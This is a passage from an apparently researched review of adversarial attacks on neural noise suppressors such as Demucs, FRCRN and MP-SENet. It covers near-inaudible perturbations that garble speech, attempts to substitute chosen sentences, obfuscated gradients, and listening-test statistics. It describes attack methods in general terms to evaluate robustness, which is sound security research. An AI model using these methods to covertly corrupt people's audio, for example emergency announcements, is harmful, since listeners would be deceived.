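Schwarzer and colleagues ran that harder test with the masking thresholds described above, lowered by 12 dB. They attacked published versions of Demucs, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet. The background SNR ranged from −10 dB, where the noise is louder than the speech, to an almost noiseless 70 dB. They tested every level with and without room echo, using the same 20 utterances each time.

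The utterances were ten-second clips of people reading English aloud, each with at least 15 words. MP-SENet ran out of memory on clips of that length, so its clips were five seconds long. (Its developers later traced the problem to a bug in the default settings.) The noise in each clip was a mix of five recordings.

Each attack ran for about an hour on one Nvidia L40S graphics card. That is 360 times the length of a ten-second clip, so the attacker has to know the recording well in advance. An hour was enough for 20,000 steps on Demucs and Full-SubNet+, 10,000 on MP-SENet and 5,000 on FRCRN. The program kept the perturbation that produced the lowest STOI.

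All four suppressors did great damage to the speech on average:

| Model | Input | Parameters (millions) | STOI change, all conditions | STOI change, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Waveform | 33.5 | −1.08 | −1.08 ± 0.18 |
| FRCRN | Spectrogram | 10.3 | −0.99 | −1.03 ± 0.16 |
| Full-SubNet+ | Spectrogram | 8.7 | −0.49 | −0.34 ± 0.25 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrogram | 2.3 | −1.25 | −1.26 ± 0.10 |

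The last column comes from a separate check at a background SNR of 30 dB with echo, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the 20 utterances.

For example, suppose an input has a STOI of 0.90. Without an attack, the suppressor might raise it to about 0.94. If an attack changes the input's score by −1.08, the output scores 0.90 − 1.08 = −0.18, so it has no useful match to the clean speech. A negative score means that the output tends to get louder where the clean speech gets quieter.

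A score of zero means that the output's rhythm is unrelated to the speech's. The search continues below zero because it only minimizes the score. The words are presumably lost by then, so the difference between −1.08 and −1.25 probably means little to a listener. Full-SubNet+'s score of −0.49 is harder to interpret, since the same input would end up at 0.41. Schwarzer and colleagues report that this model "often" produced gibberish, while the other three did so reliably.

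The attack worked in every condition, including the one with almost no noise and no echo. Only the speech itself can mask the perturbation there, so this result fills the main gap in Dong's experiments. Stricter limits on the perturbation, with thresholds lowered by 16 dB instead of 12 and forward masking fading twice as fast, weakened the attack mainly in quiet conditions. Averaged over the four models, the damage was still substantial.

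### Equal time or equal steps

Each attack had an hour, so attacks on slower models ran for fewer steps. The attack on FRCRN ran for only a quarter as many steps as the one on Demucs, which could have made FRCRN look more robust than it is. Schwarzer and colleagues defend the time limit by arguing that a model's vulnerability depends partly on how much computation an attack takes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue against such limits. They write that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust. Their view fits this case better, because an attacker who prepares for a known sentence, such as a standard evacuation announcement, can easily spare a few more hours.

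The disagreement matters little, because the check with 5,000 steps for every model gave nearly the same results. Full-SubNet+ was again by far the hardest to attack and MP-SENet the easiest. FRCRN and Demucs differed by 0.05, which is too little to rank them given how much the results varied between utterances. The gap between MP-SENet and these two is larger than chance would explain, but MP-SENet's clips were half as long, and nobody tested whether shorter clips are easier to attack.

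Both versions of the experiment measure how much damage a particular search did in a limited time. A better search could only do more damage, so the numbers are lower bounds on how vulnerable the models are.

### Four other scores

Schwarzer and colleagues also used four scores that the attack did not optimise. Like STOI, ViSQOL compares the output with the clean speech, but it estimates sound quality. NISQA and DNSMOS rate the output without a reference. The fourth is Whisper's word accuracy, which is 1 minus the word error rate (capped at 1). They used Whisper's transcript of the clean speech as the reference, so words that Whisper always gets wrong don't count against the suppressor.

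By every score, the attacked input was about as good as the original input, and the output was far worse than either. The drop was larger on the scores that use a reference (STOI, ViSQOL and word accuracy) than on NISQA and DNSMOS. When Schwarzer and colleagues varied the masking offset, they found substantial damage by every measure except NISQA and DNSMOS.

This split does little to weaken the claim that the speech is unintelligible, because NISQA and DNSMOS don't check the audio against the words the speaker said. Gibberish with a clear, voice-like sound could score fairly well on both. Word accuracy comes closest to measuring whether the words remain intelligible, and it fell sharply even though the attack never used Whisper. A recogniser can fail on speech that people understand, so the claim also needs evidence from human listeners, who could make out almost none of the words.

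### Why images seemed safer

Yan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising* that networks for denoising photographs are vulnerable too. But Schwarzer and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, describe the damage to images as mild. An attacked image denoiser outputs a somewhat noisy picture, while an attacked speech denoiser can destroy the content of the speech. They conclude that speech denoisers are far more fragile.

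The comparison may reflect the choice of attacks more than the networks themselves. Attacks on images commonly try to maximise mean squared error. On speech, attacks with that goal often only left the background noise in, which is much like leaving a picture noisy. An attack that targeted people's ability to recognise what a picture shows might harm image denoisers more than the published attacks have.

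### Why Full-SubNet+ held up better

The attack on Full-SubNet+ had a technical problem. The norm, or overall size, of the gradient often reached 10³⁰ or more, while it was in the single digits for the other three models.

Gradients can grow this large because a network is a long chain of operations, and their effects on a small change at the start multiply. If each of 100 operations doubles the change, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Engineers call this an exploding gradient. Schwarzer and colleagues don't identify which part of Full-SubNet+ causes it. Recurrent layers are a common cause, but all four models have some form of recurrence and only this one had the problem.

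A gradient of that size is useless to an attacker. STOI can change by at most 2, from 1 to −1, so a slope of 10³⁰ can hold only over a distance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, whereas the smallest possible change to a sample in a 16-bit recording is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The gradient therefore doesn't predict the effect of changing a sample. Schwarzer and colleagues limited the norm of every gradient to 10, which shortens the step but keeps its direction, and the direction is probably wrong too.

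None of this means Full-SubNet+ is safe. Harmful perturbations may be just as common as for the other models, and the search may fail to find them. Taken literally, an enormous gradient means the output is extremely sensitive to small changes in the input.

Athalye and colleagues made this argument about image classifiers. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that are missing, random, or too large or small to follow. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on such gradients. With attacks designed to get around obfuscated gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

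Two of those defences had a similar problem to Full-SubNet+. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before a classifier sees it. The PixelDefend paper reported that 46% of attacked images were still classified correctly. It dismissed attacks through the cleaning step because the gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long.

Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning step to compute the output, but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, this approximate gradient was close enough to be useful, and accuracy fell to 9%. The same method worked less well on Defense-GAN, a similar defence, where the attack succeeded for only 45% of images.

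Schwarzer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the protection of Full-SubNet+ is easy to overcome. That is a reasonable prediction, but they did not test it. The shortcut doesn't apply directly, because a noise suppressor's cleaning step is itself the target, whereas PixelDefend's is separate from the classifier under attack. An attacker who treated all of Full-SubNet+ as leaving its input unchanged would get a gradient for spoiling the input recording, which the masking thresholds do not allow.

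The attacker would instead have to find the operations that make the gradient explode and replace only those, and only when computing the gradient. The attacker could also try many perturbations without using gradients and keep those that lower STOI. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that Full-SubNet+ may be more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but they didn't run one. With 160,000 samples to adjust, the search could take a very long time.

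Some simpler checks are also missing. Nobody has reported testing Full-SubNet+ with no limit on how much noise the attacker may add. Unlimited noise can ruin any recording, so if the attack still failed, that would show that the search method is flawed. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as one of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

A model that shows none of the warning signs may still owe its apparent robustness to bad gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The diagnosis for Full-SubNet+ doesn't depend on these signs, because Schwarzer and colleagues measured the exploding gradients directly. It is unknown how much damage the attack would do with usable gradients.

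### Do size and type of input matter?

Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its type of input explains how well it resists the attack, contrary to a common view that larger networks are more robust. Their main evidence is that Full-SubNet+ and FRCRN both work on spectrograms and are similar in size (8.7 and 10.3 million parameters), yet the STOI change was −0.49 for one and −0.99 for the other.

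That comparison depends on the result that is hardest to trust. If Full-SubNet+ did well only because the search failed, its score is weak evidence of robustness. The results for the other three models are consistent with the common view, since the attack harmed the smallest, MP-SENet, most and the two larger ones less, by similar amounts. But this isn't good evidence that size matters, because the models also differ in design and training.

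Four models are too few to show whether robustness depends on size. Even if robustness had followed size perfectly, that order would occur by chance one time in 24. A better test would vary only the size. It could start with the larger and smaller variants of Demucs, attacking both with the same training data and number of steps.

The evidence on input type is even more limited, since Demucs is the only one of the four models that takes a waveform. It scored between FRCRN and MP-SENet. In Takahashi's music experiments, the waveform model lost twice as much quality as the spectrogram model, but the two networks differed in many other ways. In Dong's experiments with projected gradient descent, the waveform model, SEGAN, did slightly better than MetricGAN+. The three studies show no consistent pattern.

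Takahashi and colleagues attacked Open-Unmix with one perturbation computed as a waveform and another computed as a spectrogram. The SDR fell by 2.50 and 2.66 dB respectively, so the attacker's choice between the two seems to matter little. Whether the network itself processes sound as a waveform or a spectrogram could still matter.

It is safer to conclude that the attack worked on several quite different designs, and that no known feature of a standard suppressor reliably stops it. The evidence does not cover some newer designs, because Schwarzer and colleagues attacked only models with an exact gradient from input to output. Some suppressors first convert speech into discrete tokens, and a small change to the input either switches a token or has no effect, so an attacker would need a different method.

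Diffusion models have gradients, but computing them involves passing through the same network many times, and the result depends on random numbers. These are two of the conditions that Athalye and colleagues associate with obfuscated gradients. Makarov and colleagues did attack a diffusion model that runs its network 25 times for each output, but they aimed to replace the sentence rather than make it unintelligible.

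## Listening tests with people

The attack on noise suppressors works only if people don't notice the perturbation in the input and can't understand the output. Computed measures can give the wrong result for either. In *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020), noise that met a conventional limit of 32 dB below the recording was still easy to hear.

The two claims may concern different people. If the speaker's computer cleans the sound in a video call, someone in the same room could hear the perturbation, while the person at the other end hears only the output. Schwarzer and colleagues tested both claims on 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory, who worked online at their own pace and on their own devices. Schwarzer's group recommended headphones but did not enforce their use.

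### Writing down the words

In the transcription task, each participant typed what they heard in 18 clips and left the box blank if they heard no intelligible speech. The clips lasted five seconds because people in a pilot had struggled with ten-second clips. Each contained at least ten words, all among the 2,000 most common in English, to make the task easier for non-native speakers. Every clip had room echo and a background SNR of 30 or 50 dB.

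Six clips were attacked inputs, six were a suppressor's normal output, and six were its output under attack. The clips came in equal numbers from the experiments on Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet. The researchers left out Full-SubNet+ to focus on the most vulnerable models, so there is no listening evidence that an attack on it makes speech unintelligible.

Participants correctly identified almost none of the words in the attacked output. With 95% confidence, word accuracy was at least 0.464 lower than for the attacked input and at least 0.458 lower than for the normal output. These differences show that neither the perturbation alone nor the suppressor's normal processing accounts for the loss of intelligibility.

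The test has some flaws, but the gap is too wide for them to explain. Every listener heard a given sentence in the same condition, so the six attacked outputs may have been harder sentences than the other twelve. Schönherr and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their attack on Kaldi, because their 22 listeners all heard the same 21 utterances, with the version of each one chosen at random. Still, an unlucky selection of sentences wouldn't bring accuracy near zero when the words are common. The scoring was also strict, ignoring only capitalization, but it was equally strict in every condition.

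A more serious doubt is whether people who can't transcribe speech have understood nothing. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made distorted voice commands with an earlier team's method. In that team's own test, no listener could transcribe such commands, although a speech recogniser still could. Lepori and Firestone instead gave their listeners two options to choose from, so that guessing would score 50%:

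- Listeners picked the real command over the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time.
- After a distorted "It is no use crying over spilled", they had to choose between words such as "milk" and "medicine". They chose correctly on 67.6% of such phrases.
- They solved 64.6% of simple sums, such as "six minus two".

Schwarzer's attacked outputs probably contain less usable speech than these commands did. The earlier team's method keeps the features a recogniser needs, whereas Schwarzer's attack minimises resemblance to the original speech. But the finding still matters for standard announcements, because listeners, like the attacker, often know the words already. Someone who couldn't transcribe an evacuation order might still tell it from a fire drill announcement, but nobody has tested this on the output of an attacked suppressor.

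### Telling the clips apart

In an ABX task, a listener hears two different clips, A and B, and a third clip, X, which is a copy of one of them. The listener then says whether X matches A or B. Here, each pair consisted of the unattacked recording and its attacked version. All participants judged the same twelve pairs.

The listeners were right 59% of the time. If they heard the difference in a share d of the trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be d + (1 − d)/2, so 59% would mean they heard the difference in about 18% of the trials.

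Fifteen people each judged twelve pairs, giving 180 answers, of which about 106 were correct. Guessing would get 90 right on average. If all the answers were independent, guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, and the usual conclusion would be that people can hear the noise.

But the answers are not independent. A participant with sharp ears will do well on many pairs, and a clip with an obvious crackle will help all 15 participants. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula for the uncertainty in such a table. For 15 people and 12 clips, the variance of the average is

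σ_p² / 15 + σ_c² / 12 + σ_e² / 180

where σ_p² is the variance between people, σ_c² the variance between clips, and σ_e² the remaining luck in each answer. A test that treats the 180 answers as independent divides all three by 180. It therefore understates the contribution of the clips by a factor of 15 and that of the people by a factor of 12.

Schwarzer and colleagues dealt with this by resampling both people and clips. A computer draws 15 people at random from the 15, with repeats, and does the same with the 12 clips. If it draws one person twice and one clip three times, that person's answer on that clip counts six times. The computer then recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this many times to estimate how much the result depends on who took part and which clips they heard. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the accuracy was 47.8%, which is below 50%, so the result is not statistically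 significant.

This method is cautious, as Owen shows. For this table, its estimate of the variance is about

(14σ_p² + 17σ_c² + 3σ_e²) / 180

The correct multipliers are 12, 15 and 1. The error in the last multiplier matters most here, because a single right-or-wrong answer depends mostly on luck. Even if people and clips did not differ and every answer had a 59% chance of being right, this formula would give a lower bound of about 48.5%, close to the reported 47.8%. The lack of significance may therefore be due largely to the method. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less conservative test might find a significant difference.

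Even a well-calibrated test that found no significant difference would not show that the noise is inaudible, because the lower bound doesn't limit how high the true accuracy could be. If the uncertainty is about the same in both directions, the data are also compatible with a true accuracy of 70%, which would mean that people hear the difference in 40% of the trials.

An average near 50% could also hide a few people who hear the noise reliably, or a few clips on which everyone hears it. Schwarzer and colleagues report substantial variation between participants and between clips. However, twelve pairs are too few to distinguish people who hear the noise from lucky guessers, because about one in 14 people who guess on every pair would get at least nine right.

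The evidence suggests that the noise is hard to hear, even for audio professionals who can compare the two versions directly. The paper's abstract calls the noise "generally imperceptible", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

The test included two extra pairs with much louder perturbations to check that participants were paying attention. The masking thresholds were 16 dB above the model's estimate in these pairs and 16 dB below it in the others, a difference of 32 dB, or a factor of 40 in amplitude. A correct answer on the louder pairs shows that someone was listening, but not that their equipment and hearing were good enough for the faint noise in the other pairs.

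### Quieter noise than in the main experiments

The 16 dB reduction is stricter than the 12 dB in Schwarzer's main computer experiments and cuts the permitted amplitude by a further 37%. The noise in the listening clips was also computed on the assumption that forward masking fades twice as fast. The STOI changes from the main experiments and the 59% from the ABX task were therefore measured with different noise.

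The listening tests used stricter limits on the perturbation than the main experiments did. Any perturbation that meets the stricter limits also meets the looser ones, so an attacker under the looser limits can do at least as much damage. The transcription result therefore also supports the main experiments, but the ABX result doesn't, because the noise in the main experiments may be easier to hear.

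Every clip in the listening tests had room echo, which helps mask the adversarial noise. No listening test covered quiet recordings without echo, the hardest case for the attacker.

### Earlier listening tests

Takahashi and colleagues used a similar task for their attack on music separation. Twelve people listened to nine six-second clips. They heard the original and then two versions, and had to say which version was identical to the original. The scores, given earlier, were 75.9% for the plain energy limit and 52.8% for the power ratio. Takahashi and colleagues report 99 answers per method, but twelve people and nine clips make 108, and the percentages match 82 and 57 correct answers out of 108.

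A gap of 25 answers is hard to explain by chance. Both perturbations were about 30 dB below the music and did almost the same damage, so the difference probably comes from where the noise was. It is less certain that the power ratio makes the noise inaudible. Even if all 108 answers were independent, a true accuracy of 60% would fit the data, so this result doesn't conflict with Schwarzer's 59%. The noise in Takahashi's main attacks was about 7 dB quieter than in the listening test, so it should have been harder to hear, whereas Schwarzer's mismatch runs in the opposite direction.

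Qin and colleagues found that how often people noticed an attack depended on what they were asked. They recruited 80 people online and gave each one of three tests. People who heard a single clip reported noise in 23% of the attacked clips and 19% of the originals, not a significant difference. But when people heard both versions and had to pick the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time. In the last test, people called the original and the attacked clip identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% when they heard the same clip twice.

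| Test | Sound | Limit on the noise | Correct (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Speech | Frequency masking, no offset | 66% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Music | Total energy | 75.9% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Music | Power ratio | 52.8% |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Speech with echo | Frequency and temporal masking, −16 dB | 59% |

The tasks and listeners differed, so the table can't rank the last two methods. Schwarzer's method scored lower than Qin's, as one would expect from stricter thresholds, but for the same reason the results can't show that the thresholds caused the gap.

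All four results come from direct comparisons, which make an attack easier to notice than it would be in most real situations. Someone on a call has no clean copy for comparison and would probably blame a faint crackle on the connection. Qin's single-clip test is more relevant to an attacker who only wants to avoid suspicion, but it is easy to bias. When Qin and colleagues repeated it with obviously noisy attacked clips, people reported noise in only 6% of the originals, down from 19%.

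Schönherr and colleagues also found that the noise lowered perceived sound quality but did not interfere with understanding. Their listeners got 12.6% of the words wrong in both the original and the attacked recordings. In a separate test, 27 people rated the sound quality of several versions next to the original, and they usually rated the original higher.

### Tests that would settle audibility

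To show that noise is inaudible, researchers would have to choose a limit in advance, such as 55% accuracy in an ABX task, and then show that listeners' true accuracy is below it. If listeners are guessing, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 620 independent answers. Schwarzer's test had 180 answers, and they were not independent.

Recruiting more people would not make up for having few clips. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across clips, twelve clips leave a standard error of about 3 points, however many people take part. A hundred clips would reduce it to 1 point. Tests on this scale are feasible. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips, and at least five people rated each pair.

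The test should also use noise at several strengths, including the −12 dB offset from the main experiments. If accuracy rose steadily from 50% as the noise got louder, researchers could see where people begin to hear it. They would also know that the panel could hear faint noise, which they can't learn from two very loud check pairs. The playback volume should match the level that the masking model assumes.

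A test that asks people whether two clips sound the same should include some identical pairs, to measure how often listeners report a difference between identical clips. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gave 35 participants 30 pairs, 9 of which were identical.

Hearing-aid users need a separate test because the masking formulas describe normal hearing. Hearing loss raises the threshold in quiet and often makes it harder to separate sounds that are close in pitch, so many users should find the perturbation harder to hear than Schwarzer's participants did. But a hearing aid amplifies quiet sounds, which could make some of the noise audible again. People with hearing loss also tend to have more trouble with distorted speech, so a weaker attack might be enough to make it unintelligible to them. The test should play normal and attacked output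 through aids fitted to each user and count the words they understand. It should also include the sound that reaches the eardrum directly, since users with mild hearing loss may still be able to follow the speaker that way.

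## Experiments on replacing one sentence with another

Listeners can tell that something is wrong when speech is garbled, but not when they hear a clear sentence with different words. Three groups have tried to make a noise suppressor output a sentence of their choice, and their summaries seem to disagree. Dong and colleagues report that they replaced the words. Schwarzer and colleagues got only a trace of the new sentence. Makarov and colleagues succeeded with two kinds of model but had much less success with a third. The results look more consistent when compared by how much noise each group allowed itself to add.

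### A warning in place of a conversation

Dong and colleagues wanted to replace private speech with a warning to whoever was recording it. They attacked MetricGAN+ with their two-term method, which penalises large perturbations but sets no hard limit on their size. In their printed example, the speaker says "he claimed his insurance company contested the damages not the restaurant", with background noise as strong as the speech. After the attack, a recogniser transcribed the suppressor's output as "we have to look at everything before we make any final decision". This exactly matched the target sentence, which came from a different speaker.

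The average result was worse. Dong and colleagues report a word error rate of 33.75% against the target, so about a third of the words were wrong. It is unclear how many recordings this covers. The 2022 paper describes one attacked recording and one target, with results averaged over six noise levels, although its set-up lists only five. The printed target has 12 words, and no whole number of errors across five or six transcripts would give 33.75%, so the figure probably includes some other sentence.

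Neither version of the paper gives the loudness of the perturbation in this test or reports what people heard. The result is good evidence that a suppressor can output a different sentence, but weak evidence that an attacker can hide the noise that causes this.

### High scores for barely audible speech

Schwarzer and colleagues kept the perturbation under their masking thresholds, lowered by the usual 12 dB. They tried three kinds of target: real speech from the same speaker, real speech from other speakers, and synthetic speech from voice-cloning systems such as MaskGCT. The last two kinds did not work.

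With same-speaker targets, the researchers could hear "at most a faint robotic hint of the target speech" in the outputs, although the STOI scores looked very good. The output scored higher against the target than against the original speech, and some outputs scored above 0.5 against the target.

The objective is part of the problem. It was the STOI against the target minus the STOI against the original, so the search can raise it just by making the original sentence unintelligible. Gibberish that scores 0.3 against the target and −0.2 against the original has a difference of 0.5, even though nobody could understand either sentence in it.

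STOI is also better at detecting failure than success. A very low score reliably indicates unintelligible speech, because the words are lost when the rise and fall of the frequency bands is badly wrong. A moderately high score only means that these patterns partly match. The speech may still lack the detail within each band or be too quiet relative to the other sounds, and fixing either problem would not raise the score that the search maximises.

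Developers of suppressors have the same difficulty when they train on the score they report. *The PESQetarian* (2024) describes suppressors built to demonstrate this problem with PESQ. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026) describes an extreme case: barely perceptible changes to a waveform produced record scores for predicted quality and speaker similarity. The report calls these scores "perceptually meaningless".

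Adding more terms to the objective may not be enough. According to *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026), a flawed score can harm a suppressor's results on other measures even when developers combine it with an ordinary distance.

Schwarzer and colleagues were more optimistic about attackers' prospects in the first version of their paper, from March 2025. The published version lists the targeted attack among its mixed or negative results, although they still suggest that a better objective could make it work.

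### One hundred pairs of sentences

Makarov and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments. They trained their own suppressors (a direct model, a mask model and a diffusion model) on a dataset with 86 hours of speech, using NCSN++ as the backbone for all of them. The diffusion model is a smaller SGMSE+ that takes 25 steps. Because the backbone and the data are the same, a difference in vulnerability is easier to attribute to the type of model than it would be with public models.

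They then drew 100 random pairs of recordings of similar length from a test set with six speakers. Each pair had a noisy speech recording to attack and a clean one to use as the target. The attack ran for 150 steps and minimised the squared error between the output's spectrogram and the target's. The gate with tolerance λ and the energy budget ε described earlier limited the attack.

Five versions of the Whisper recogniser transcribed each output, and the researchers averaged the five WERs against the target sentence. They also used POLQA to compare the attacked input with the original recording, on a scale from 1 to a little under 5. These are some of the results for the direct model:

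| Tolerance λ | Budget ε | WER against target | Perturbation SNR | POLQA of attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | unlimited | 0.02 | −2.9 dB | 1.34 |
| 40 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 10.0 dB | 2.98 |
| 20 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 0.49 | 12.1 dB | 3.05 |
| 0 dB | 10 | 1.37 | 7.9 dB | 2.55 |
| 20 dB | 6 | 0.45 | 21.2 dB | 4.03 |
| 20 dB | 3 | 1.17 | 32.5 dB | 4.59 |

The 0.02 in the first row is less alarming than it looks. An attacker with no limits doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the model, because they can cancel the recording and put the target in its place:

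δ = target − recording

If the two have equal energy and are unrelated, this δ has twice the energy of the recording, so the perturbation SNR is −3 dB. The attack averaged −2.9 dB, so its noise was about as loud as a plain swap's. This row is a check that the search works on the direct model, but it isn't evidence of a security problem.

With a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, the perturbation has about a twentieth of the recording's energy, and Whisper's errors amount to about a fifth of the target's words. The typical result was probably better, because the standard deviation across pairs was 1.02, which is very large for an average of 0.20. For example, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same if 99 clips had a WER of 0.1 and one had a WER of 10 because Whisper got stuck in a loop.

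With no tolerance the WER was 1.37, so the attack failed completely.

### Loud noise worked and quiet noise didn't

Substitution therefore succeeded only when the experimenters let the noise rise well above the masking threshold. Schwarzer and colleagues failed with noise kept 12 dB below the threshold, while Dong and colleagues, who set no hard limit, had some success. The three studies agree more than their abstracts suggest, and none of them shows an attacker using inaudible noise to replace one sentence with another.

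However, the zero-tolerance row is a poor test of whether such an attack is possible. The noise in that row was 5 dB louder than with a tolerance of 20 dB, yet the attack was less effective. A strict gate slows the search without removing the noise already there, so the attack may have failed more because of the gate than because of the suppressor.

Varying the energy budget gives better evidence. Cutting it from 10 to 6 made the noise 8 dB quieter and raised the WER from 0.20 to 0.45. Cutting it to 3 made the noise very quiet, with a POLQA score of 4.59, but the new sentence no longer came through. The attack weakens gradually as the noise gets quieter, so a better search might still improve it somewhat. Makarov and colleagues ran 150 steps per attack, while Schwarzer's group ran between 5,000 and 20,000 to make speech unintelligible.

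The faint robotic speech that Schwarzer and colleagues heard has two possible explanations. Their limit may leave too little room for a new sentence, or STOI may have led the search to the wrong kind of sound. Nobody has reported an experiment that minimises squared error to the target, as Makarov and colleagues did, under Schwarzer's thresholds and for thousands of steps. Such an experiment would separate the two explanations. If it also failed, the tight limit would be the likely cause.

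Makarov paired sentences from six speakers at random, so most pairs presumably combined two different voices. The attack on the direct model still worked, so a change of voice can't be an obstacle in itself. It may become one under a strict limit, because a masking threshold allows the most added noise at frequencies where the original voice is strong, and another person's voice needs energy at other frequencies.

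### A mask gives little protection

The mask model was only slightly harder to attack this way than the direct model, even though it can only rescale the sound it receives. With a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, Makarov and colleagues measured a WER of 0.23 for the mask model and 0.20 for the direct model, with equally loud noise. The new sentence sounded worse when the mask model produced it, with a POLQA score against the target of 1.57, compared with 1.81 for the direct model.

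The recordings probably made this easy. They have background SNRs between −2.5 and 17.5 dB, so almost every cell of the spectrogram contains some noise for the mask to amplify or reduce. A nearly silent recording would contain much less noise for the mask to alter, so the attacker would have to add more of the sound. Makarov and colleagues did not test this.

### What a listener would hear

None of the three papers reports a listening test of the replaced sentences. Dong's and Makarov's groups judged the output with speech recognisers and computed scores, while Schwarzer and colleagues listened to it themselves, so the same faint sentence might count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

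The computed scores suggest that the replaced sentences sounded poor when the attack was limited. Without limits, the direct model's output got a POLQA score of 4.09 against the target, close to a perfect copy. With a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, the score fell to 1.81. The score from DistillMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings, fell from 4.16 to 2.54. De Oliveira's experiment showed that strong recognisers can outperform people on degraded speech, so listeners may well recognise fewer of the new words than Whisper did.

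These word error rates are in one respect more trustworthy than Schwarzer's STOI scores. Makarov and colleagues optimised squared error and never used Whisper in the attack, so the attack could not be tuned to exploit Whisper's mistakes.

All three groups tried to replace whole sentences, which is harder than many attackers would need. Removing the word "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, and this takes only a fraction of a second of silence. Dong's untargeted attack already aimed at silence, though for the whole recording. An attack on a single word would be closer to the experiments that make speech unintelligible, which did work under strict limits, and it could be dangerous even if full substitution remains out of reach. None of the three studies tried it. (An attacker who can poison the training data has another way to change the content, according to Zhou and colleagues.)

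### The diffusion model was harder to steer

Makarov and colleagues were concerned that suppressors become riskier as they become more expressive, because a network that generates speech might change what a sentence means, which a traditional filter can hardly do. Their results partly contradict this, because the diffusion model, the only generative one of the three, was the hardest to attack.

With a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, the WER was 0.80 for the diffusion model and 0.20 for the direct model. The noise was also 5 dB louder. Relaxing the tolerance to 40 dB lowered the diffusion model's WER only to 0.71. With no limits, it was still 0.47, and the perturbation had about 12 times the energy of the recording.

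The paper concludes that diffusion models with random sampling are robust "by design". Mosteller (2026), in *6 Papers at ICASSP 2026*, an announcement from the Hamburg research group, likewise says that they "show inherent robustness". To find the source of the resistance, Makarov and colleagues varied the diffusion model and attacked each variant without limits:

| Variant | WER against target | Perturbation SNR |
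|---|---|---|
| Standard (25 steps, noise scale 0.5) | 0.47 | −11.0 dB |
| Random noise frozen | 0.27 | −7.7 dB |
| 15 steps | 0.22 | −6.6 dB |
| 35 steps | 0.57 | −13.5 dB |
| Noise scale 0.3 | 0.69 | −15.3 dB |
| Noise scale 0.7 | 0.28 | −11.5 dB |

Freezing the noise means using the same random numbers at every step of the attack, so the model always gives the same output for the same input. The other scores follow the same pattern. For example, the output's POLQA score against the target rose from 2.28 to 3.03 with frozen noise.

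### A robust model or a failed search?

Every number in that table comes from an attack with unlimited noise, which makes the claim of inherent robustness doubtful. An attacker with no limits can replace the original recording with the target one, at a perturbation SNR of about −3 dB. The diffusion model would then receive the clean target sentence, and any decent suppressor returns clean speech nearly unchanged, so a perturbation that works almost certainly exists. The perturbation found by the search had about six times as much energy as this swap, but the WER was still 0.47.

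The search therefore missed an easy solution, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. If the search fails where success is almost guaranteed, its failure under tighter limits is weak evidence about the model.

Randomness is one likely reason. Write f_ξ for the diffusion model with a particular set of random numbers ξ. Each step of the attack draws a new ξ and computes a gradient that is correct for that draw, but the next draw may call for a different change. The standard remedy, called expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over K draws before taking a step:

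g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(f_ξₖ(x + δ))

Averaging over 20 independent draws cuts the random part of the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

Makarov and colleagues don't describe any such averaging. Ordinary gradient descent does some of it anyway, because successive steps use different draws and their errors partly cancel. But that takes many steps, and 150 gradients are few for a perturbation with so many values to adjust.

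Researchers who test diffusion models on images use far more gradients. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) studied diffusion models that clean an image before a classifier classifies it. They averaged over 20 draws at each of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradients per attack, and found that earlier tests had overestimated how well this cleaning protects the classifier.

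Much of the overestimate came from how those tests computed the gradient. With one popular method, a classifier behind a diffusion model called DiffPure got 74.4% of attacked images right. When Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly through a sequence of denoising steps, this fell to 46.8%. Makarov and colleagues avoided that mistake by computing the gradient through all 25 steps. To save memory, they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Their attack computes the gradient for each draw carefully but takes little account of the variation between draws.

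### How much of the protection comes from randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much randomness can distort such a test. They used a diffusion model to clean small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Without an attack, the classifier behind it got about 86% of the images right. The accuracy under attack depended heavily on how the attacker handled the random numbers:

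| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| One random draw per gradient | 71.9% |
| Gradients averaged over draws | 59.3% |
| Random numbers frozen for attack and test | 23.7% |

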